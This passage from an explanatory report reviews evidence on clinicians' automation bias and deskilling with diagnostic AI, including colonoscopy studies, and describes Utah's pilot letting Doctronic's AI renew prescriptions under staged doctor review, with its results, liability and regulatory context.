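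A larger American experiment included wrong advice and found that the form of the explanation mattered. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short text and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

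| GPT-4's output | First diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with the step-by-step argument was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think, plausibly, that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists find the faulty step, but radiologists who saw the argument followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out an argument, so some of the gain probably came from better advice. In cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the argument gave no significant advantage.

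The result for lists is more surprising, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one. A list may look as if someone has already considered the alternatives. But GPT-4 made its mistakes in different cases depending on the format, so the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been more believable.

### Less time to check

The Lahore doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, with no patient in front of them and nobody waiting. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists time limits and tiredness among the things that could make automation bias worse. The trial did not vary either, and there is little direct evidence of their effects.

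The closest test comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts worked under time pressure on half of the images. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of genetic test. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer.

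Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but rushed experts relied more on the AI's estimate and made larger errors when it misled them. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, counts 38 right judgements that the AI overturned and 29 wrong ones that it corrected. On that measure, the AI did more harm than good, even though it brought the estimates closer to the true percentage on average. With so few reversals, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on their frequency.

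Researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a doctor first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* used this measure in a triage experiment designed to exhaust doctors with binders of records and a time limit. The weight they gave to the model's advice did not change during the experiment or with the time of day, but the researchers could not be sure that the doctors had become tired.

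In the Spanish simulation, the AI's benefit seemed smaller when a doctor had done many consultations in the previous two hours, but larger towards the end of her 20 cases. Neither pattern was statistically significant, and if both reflect fatigue, they suggest opposite effects.

Other experiments show that time pressure weakens the skills doctors need to check advice. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology, working without AI, answered 73.2% of questions correctly with no time limit and 49.6% with one. A rushed doctor therefore has more to gain from good advice but is less able to recognise bad advice. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people answered clinical questions, then tried again with a search tool for medical literature. Searching raised their accuracy by 28.6 points under low time pressure but by only 10.3 points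 under high pressure.

None of these experiments both gave emergency doctors wrong advice from an LLM and varied how much time they had. The Lahore design could be adapted to do this by giving some doctors 75 minutes for the six cases and others 30. Until someone does, hospitals that rely on doctors to catch an AI tool's mistakes in a crowded department will have evidence mostly from people who had time to think.

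## Loss of skill: the Polish colonoscopy study

A doctor can catch an AI tool's mistake only if she knows enough to recognise a wrong answer. If regular use of the tool erodes that knowledge, her checks become less useful. The best-known measurement of such a loss among practising clinicians comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The work is very different from a GP's or an emergency doctor's, but it has a standard measure of performance, which makes a decline easier to detect.

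That measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. The AI analyses the camera's picture and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

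### Six percentage points

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before this change with those done on AI-off days in the three months after it. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while doctors were getting used to the tool.

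In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before they started using AI and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma after the change compared with before was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

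The doctors were still using AI on other days, although Fortune (2025) describes it as having been taken away. Doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, so the drop might well reflect reduced attention among doctors who have grown used to a box appearing on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A lapse of attention would be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill, but just as bad for the patient examined that day.

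The study found no similar drop for the most dangerous growths. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it. These growths were too few to rule out a loss.

### Busier centres and different patients

All 19 doctors were exposed to AI, so the study has no comparison group that carried on without it. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

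The workload at the four centres rose after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The usual check is to compare how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, but the researchers had no data on this.

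The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. Age can't explain much of the drop in detection, because the share of patients aged 60 or over would have to fall by about 29 percentage points to account for all of it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that detection should have risen, because the second group had more men, who have more adenomas. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, and people from the waiting list may have been at lower risk in ways the data don't show.

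The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period do not fit the deskilling explanation easily. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI. The gap could be due to chance. If it is real, hurried work or healthier patients would explain it at least as well as a loss of skill, because the AI should have pointed out many of the growths that an inattentive doctor would miss.

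The drop was also uneven. It was largest at the centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7%, which fell by 12 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance.

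Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period so that the doctors' skills would have little time to change for other reasons. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

### The letters

In one of several letters the journal later published about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some apparent deskilling may be "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might spend more effort on exposing every part of the bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish study found no sign of a compensating improvement, although it measured little besides detection.

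Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about flat growths called sessile serrated lesions, which AI does little to help doctors find. The study's detection rate did not include these lesions. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss could be greater for such lesions, because seeing them takes more effort. They call their study hypothesis-generating and say that trials must now establish whether the effect is real. Much of the discussion of their result has been less cautious. Healthcare in Europe (2025), for example, quotes a comment that describes it as "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

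The researchers also suggested that deskilling had made AI look more helpful than it was in earlier trials. If doctors who use AI on some days do worse on days without it, a trial that compares those days will exaggerate the benefit. A large American study avoids most of this problem by comparing hospitals. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen Veterans hospitals that received AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. A drop in unaided skill among AI users can't explain the gain of almost five points relative to the comparison hospitals, because those hospitals had not received the devices. The study did not report how well the doctors with AI performed when it was off.

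### Japan and Norway find no decline

Two other studies looked for the same loss and did not find it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the rooms had AI, so doctors regularly worked both with and without it, as in Poland. Unaided detection improved among doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand and did not change significantly among the others.

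*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted patients with at least one growth of 5 mm or more, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the others.

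| | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 experienced | On some days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Japan | 53, no novices | In some rooms, while using AI in others | Did not fall in three years |
| Norway | 6 experienced | After the AI had gone | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Norway | 7 inexperienced | After the AI had gone | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

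For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for detection in the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely in that group, though a smaller one is possible. But AI had not improved their detection rate, which was 26.7% with it, and doctors who get little benefit from a tool may never come to depend on it.

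Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. This would explain why the Norwegian and Polish results differ, but not the result in Japan, where the doctors kept using AI on other patients and still did not get worse. The Japanese study also has weaknesses. Over three years, doctors could improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill, and the team included developers of the AI system, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The editorial calls the result reassuring, but it wrongly says the Polish drop was greatest among less experienced doctors, when every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

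It is also uncertain whether adenoma detection measures the right skill. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suspect that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. The team argues that the patients in the two groups probably differed, because cancers averaging 2 cm across are hard to overlook. Both explanations are possible, and neither concerns a loss of skill.

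Together, the three studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced doctors. A short-term drop in attention remains plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one study, and the doubled workload in that study is a serious alternative explanation.

### Skills that never form

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, use "never-skilling" for the failure to develop an essential ability because AI does the work during training. They distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of a skill already learned, and from "mis-skilling", in which a clinician learns a wrong habit from the AI's errors.

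*Don't let AI steal your first thought* (BMJ, 2026) argues that never-skilling is worth worrying about. If an AI always produces the first list of possible diagnoses, trainees don't practise producing one and may be unable to notice what the AI's list has missed. This is plausible, and it would be harder to detect than deskilling because there is no earlier performance to compare with. An editorial described by Calafiore warns that AI could hide a trainee's weakness until someone takes the AI away.

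The little direct evidence from colonoscopy doesn't support the fear so far. In Norway, AI raised the inexperienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. After AI was removed, the rate was 36.3%, but their patients were then older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment, the rate was not clearly different from the rate at the start (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate change. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so none of them learned the basics with AI.

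Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%) and seemed to take about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, a careful habit they may have learned from the AI's frequent alerts.

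That is the opposite of never-skilling, but the study compares only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research finding that trainees' detection rates can range from 14% to 36%. One gifted or careless doctor could therefore produce a five-point gap between two groups of three, however many patients each doctor examined.

Findings from colonoscopy may also not apply to diagnosis in general. A trainee who sees a box around a growth still has to look at the growth and learns a little each time, while one who reads a finished diagnosis can skip the reasoning.

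### Habits learned from a faulty tool

The evidence for mis-skilling comes from experiments. In three of them, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people did a simulated diagnostic task, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. When the AI's help stopped, those who had used it kept making the same errors.

This differs from accepting bad advice in the moment, as the doctors in Lahore did, because the AI was no longer giving any. It is also more troubling than ordinary deskilling in one respect, because a doctor who has learned a wrong rule may be confident in it, while one whose skills have faded may know that she is rusty. But people in an experiment are new to the task, and the AI may be their main source of information about it. A GP who has treated ear infections for 20 years has much more experience to weigh against a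 tool's mistake.

### What good feedback can teach

If people can learn errors from a tool, they can presumably learn correct habits too, as the Nairobi clinicians may have done when they began to trigger fewer red alerts.

Trials in medical education give more direct evidence. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with a computer aid scored an average of 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. With about four trainees in each group, the result is only suggestive.

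A larger trial, *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, randomly assigned 45 first-year trainees to study with textbooks and medical websites, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and a weekly tutorial in which a senior doctor corrected its answers. The group with the tutorial did best. The tutorial replaced an hour of private study, so the advantage didn't come from extra time. A human teacher who corrects the AI may help trainees learn from it and stop them from learning its mistakes, but a busy clinic may not have an hour a week for this.

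### What carries over to emergency and primary care

Sánchez searched for studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI in any specialty. The resulting review relies only on the Polish study for direct evidence of lost skill and omits the Japanese and Norwegian results. Applying any of the three to an emergency department therefore requires judgement.

The risk probably depends on how a tool fits into the work. A triage nurse who sees a suggested urgency level for every patient is much like a doctor who always has a box on the screen, and over time she might put less effort into her own assessment. Clinicians in Nairobi write down their own findings and plan before AI Consult comments on them, so they still practise making a diagnosis. Doctors in Haifa were at less risk because they often left SHAKED closed. A tool like AMIE, which questions the patient first, could instead weaken history-taking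 skills, and trainees would be most at risk.

Clinicians should still have the skills they use every day, such as judging how ill a child looks, when the software occasionally fails. The greater concern is skills they seldom use but would need during a failure. An emergency doctor might have to recognise a heart attack from an unusual ECG, suspect a torn aorta, or use a dizzy patient's eye movements to tell a stroke from something harmless. A GP might have to spot the one feverish patient in hundreds who has sepsis. Clinicians get little practice at these tasks even without AI, and a tool that prompts them each time could take that practice away.

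Such a loss would also be hard to measure. Doctors find an adenoma in roughly a quarter of colonoscopies, and a laboratory confirms it, while reviewers judged that English GPs missed a chance at diagnosis in only 4.3% of consultations, and they often disagreed. If using AI made GPs a fifth more likely to miss such a chance when working without it, researchers would need about 9,000 consultations from before AI was introduced and another 9,000 unaided ones from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single hospital would see enough torn aortas to detect a similar decline in diagnosing them.

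### Days without the tool, and other safeguards

The most common proposal is for clinicians to work regularly without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have periodic sessions without AI and formal tests of their ability. van de Sande and colleagues recommend practice without AI for qualified doctors as well, and separate records of each doctor's performance with and without it. Neither letter reports a test of these measures.

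The Polish study's results are discouraging for AI-off days. After AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, yet their detection fell. If the drop was real, unaided practice alone did not prevent it. Doctors may treat an AI-off day as a day with a missing tool unless they know that someone is measuring their unaided work. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they showed no decline. AI-off days might have helped them, but nobody compared them with doctors who used AI all the time.

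Another safeguard is for doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The BMJ article recommends this for the sake of trainees' reasoning. Some of the LLM trials used this order, but they measured immediate accuracy, not whether skills lasted. Doctors can also come to treat a required first answer as a formality, and those in the French kidney trial may have put less effort into answers they knew they could revise. A hospital could discourage this by scoring the first answers.

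Simulation seems better suited to rare emergencies. A doctor might work with the AI off for a month without seeing a torn aorta, but she could practise on three in an afternoon of simulation. van de Sande and colleagues list simulation as one way to practise with the AI disabled, but they offer no evidence about how often doctors would need it.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* repeated the kind of experiment that Vicente and Matute had run, in which people classified tissue samples with an AI that was consistently wrong about one type, and then without it. People warned that the AI could make mistakes picked up less of its bias. A warning takes almost no effort, so it is worth giving. But the unaided phase of the first experiment included only five samples of the type the AI had misclassified, and clinicians who see the same warning every day for a year may stop noticing it. Planted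 errors misled the Lahore doctors even after their AI training.

### An argument for less AI and for more

People draw opposite conclusions from the risk of skill loss. Some want to limit AI because clinicians must be able to work when it fails and overrule it when it is wrong. Others reply that clinicians whose skills have faded are less able to check a good tool, so hospitals should rely less on them and more on the tool.

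The Polish figures can be used to argue for limiting AI or for using more of it. People who want to limit it can point to the fall from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards on days without it. But the rate was 25.3% on days with AI, which others can use to argue that doctors who are used to AI should always have it. The difference between AI and non-AI days could be due to chance, but this argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and each increase in AI use would make the next easier to justify.

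How much the loss of skill matters depends on the reason for keeping the skill, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI raises detection by five percentage points while it is on, as in the Veterans hospitals, and lowers it by six while it is off, as in Poland. Patients as a group would then be better off with AI as long as it was off for less than about 45% of colonoscopies. No hospital would tolerate software that failed that often, so on these assumptions occasional outages justify having a backup plan but not restricting the tool.

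The need to catch errors while the tool is working is a better reason to protect skill, since it applies to every patient, but it is stronger for some tasks than for others. The blogger samirgrovermd argues that insisting on manual work is inefficient where a safe automated method exists, and that the profession should decide which skills to let go and which to keep at a safe minimum. That is sensible for tasks where clinicians rarely catch the tool's errors. Where they often do, letting the skill fade removes a safeguard, and accuracy figures measured while clinicians could still correct the tool won't show the loss.

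Choosing between these courses requires comparing the tool alone with the tool plus a clinician who has used it for years. This comparison isn't possible in colonoscopy, because a doctor still has to steer the camera.

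## Prescription renewal without a doctor in Utah

A prescription renewal involves no physical work, so software could do it alone, but American law lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In January 2026, Utah announced that it would relax this rule for Doctronic, a company whose AI chatbot answers health questions, so that its AI could renew some prescriptions for people in the state. This is the clearest legal experiment so far in replacing clinicians with AI in primary care. Seven months later, however, doctors were still approving every renewal.

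### Why renewals came first

Prescription renewals are frequent and mostly follow a pattern. A clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, so all that remains is to check whether anything has changed that makes it unwise to continue. In its proposal, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after asking standard questions, and that this still takes up a lot of their time. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

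A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription. But his examples include people who can't afford the drug, and a quicker renewal won't help them.

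Doctors object that a renewal is also a chance to check on the patient. The American College of Physicians wrote to Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, that a refill request can reveal a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. Smith was already inclined to agree. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, quotes him as saying that when he sees people after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed.

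An AI can detect some of these changes by asking the patient whether she is pregnant or has started another drug. But she may not know that her kidneys are failing or that her blood pressure has fallen too low, because someone has to measure those things.

Many ordinary renewals don't include such checks either. The memorandum describes clinicians who approve requests from a queue, with little review of recent tests. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's permission. These are fairer comparisons for the AI than a full appointment, but the state's AI office concedes that they aren't conclusive. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Past results also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's AI handles.

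### What the AI may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. The list excludes controlled drugs, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

According to the memorandum, the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and five statins, which lower cholesterol. Kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, according to the same memorandum. This weakens the office's argument that access to full medical records would add little safety because the riskiest drugs are already excluded.

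To get a renewal, patients prove their identity through an outside service and upload a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then confirms the drug, the dose and the reason for taking it, and asks how well the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in health and whether the patient has had any tests that were due.

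The AI hands the case to a doctor if the database shows a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is complex or falls outside the AI's guidelines. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists know which renewals came from the AI and can refer them to Doctronic's doctors. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or remotely.

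A prescription renewed by the AI can carry a doctor's name even if no doctor has considered it. The agreement protects clinicians from state licensing action for being the named prescriber on these renewals, provided they don't deal directly with the patient. It also exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient, although Doctronic must log the AI's decisions. The patient's own GP may therefore not hear about the renewal or anything the patient told the AI.

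### Three rounds of review

Doctors' involvement is supposed to shrink in three phases. Utah's second renewal pilot, with a company called Legion, has a similar design but covers only psychiatric drugs. The table compares the Doctronic agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the Legion agreement.

| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | A doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy gets it | Same, and doctors must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time |
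| Next 1,000 | A doctor reviews each renewal afterwards | Same, with agreement above 99% |
| After that | Doctors review 5–10% each month | Doctors review a random sample each month |

The Doctronic agreement counts patients, while Legion's counts requests. The more important difference is that Doctronic's uses how often the AI agrees with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. The state can decide when the AI is safe enough, but the public has no preset figure to check that decision against.

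The first two phases are also too small to rule out rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 seriously harmed a patient, and each patient had one renewal, the chance of seeing no such harm would be 78% among the first 250 patients and 29% among all 1,250. Reviewers might notice a dangerous renewal before it hurt anyone, but only if the AI's notes contained the necessary facts.

### What the early figures show

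After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Disagreements between the AI and the doctors were rated no higher than "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

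In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the handovers. The table converts these percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
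|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 needed more information first |
| Hand over to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 were overly cautious |

For every 1,000 requests, the AI acting without doctors would have sent the pharmacy about 65 renewals that a reviewer wanted to look into first. A second doctor then reviewed these disputed renewals, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The second doctor must therefore have approved about two-thirds of the disputed renewals. But second doctors seem not to have reviewed the other renewals, and they might have objected to some that the first doctor had approved. Even 97% would fall short of Legion's first pass mark, if approval is measured the same way under both agreements.

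The state published these figures, but they come from Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. They could easily miss a question it should have asked. They were also reviewing a recommendation the AI had already made, which creates a risk of automation bias. The state has since started an independent review.

Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81%. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether to continue an old drug, so the study provides little evidence about the safety of renewals. Pavelle also describes repeat use as "off the charts", which suggests that patients like the service but doesn't show that it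 is safe.

Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because some handovers were unnecessary. The trade-off is the same as in setting the threshold on a sepsis alarm. Unless the AI also gets better at telling which cases need a doctor, reducing the 87 unnecessary handovers will probably add to the 65 premature renewals.

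### Who pays, and who finds out

The state agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against Doctronic for these renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Patients can still sue. But Doctronic wrote in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the licensing board, lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

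Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor normally would be. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. That should make it easier to pay a patient who wins a claim, but the patient would still have to establish who was at fault.

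Every month, Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed and what users complained about, and include a random sample of cases. It must also report harm from a renewal, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient on a blood thinner bleeds and goes to an emergency department, the staff there may have no reason to tell Doctronic. So the absence of reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety than a follow-up of every patient would be.

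### The licensing board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that doctors were still checking every renewal. This was a good answer about the current phase, but the board was also worried about what would come after it.

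Smith's main example was blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the AI office proposed stricter rules for blood thinners. Patients would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, have up-to-date laboratory results on file and see a doctor after about 90 days, followed by a doctor's review twice a year. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring a blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. According to the slides, the state did remove one drug and clarify the process for others.

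These changes are a partial concession to the board's argument, because they bring doctors and tests back in for drugs the state had originally considered suitable for the AI. The office preferred that Doctronic recommend sharing medical records, or offer a free telehealth appointment, and record the reasons when patients declined. It did not require access to the records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude some of the people with most to gain. Without the AI, they may realistically get no drug at all, whereas for someone with a good GP, it may replace a useful check.

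The original agreement was for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. Coverage from October 2026, such as *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), still describes Doctronic's pilot alongside newer ones. The second phase may involve less review than the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires them to check all of the next 1,000 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing, so this could be a real change or a reporter's error.

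In October, Utah gave AI a larger role by allowing a system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two further pilots, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans. The state has also asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 proposals.

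Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. The acne pilot does not quite fit that description, because it involves a different company, which needed separate approval. But only nine months earlier, the state had presented the ban on new prescriptions as one of the main safeguards in Doctronic's pilot.

### Software that advises and software that acts

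Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner, which may be why the agreement provides for a named prescriber. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease also counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support software. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, not a patient, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must also let the professional review the basis for its advice, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

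The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, treats time-critical advice more strictly because a clinician who must act at once has little chance to review the basis for the advice and is more likely to accept a wrong answer. The pathology experiment gives this some support, since rushed experts relied more on the AI's estimates. A sepsis alarm in an emergency department is therefore likely to count as a device, while an LLM that comments on a GP's routine plan may not. The 2026 version is more lenient about single recommendations. The FDA says it generally won't enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software for giving only one recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate.

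The exemption assumes that doctors who can review the reasoning will catch the mistakes. Skin doctors accepted CORA's wrong answers when its citations looked convincing, which gives reason to doubt this assumption even when doctors are not under time pressure.

An AI that decides for a patient does not fit the exemption, because no professional reviews its advice. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Perrone reports that some experts think it now falls under the FDA's authority, and that the executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA told Perrone it had not authorised any AI chatbots, but it has signalled it will take a hands-off approach. In practice, an alarm that warns an emergency doctor about sepsis could face stricter federal scrutiny than an AI that renews a blood thinner by itself.

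The European Union regulates both kinds of software more strictly. Its Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. The regulation has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can review. EU rules on cross-border care define a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession, so a renewal authorised only by an AI would not qualify.

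### A licence for the AI

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* in May 2026 that regulators license clinical AI much as they license doctors. Utah's slides outline a similar model as one long-term possibility. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would then discipline it as it does doctors. A residency is the supervised practice that American doctors complete after medical school, and Doctronic's three phases already roughly resemble one. Under such a system, a licence could, for example, limit an AI to renewals and require a new assessment before it could write first prescriptions.

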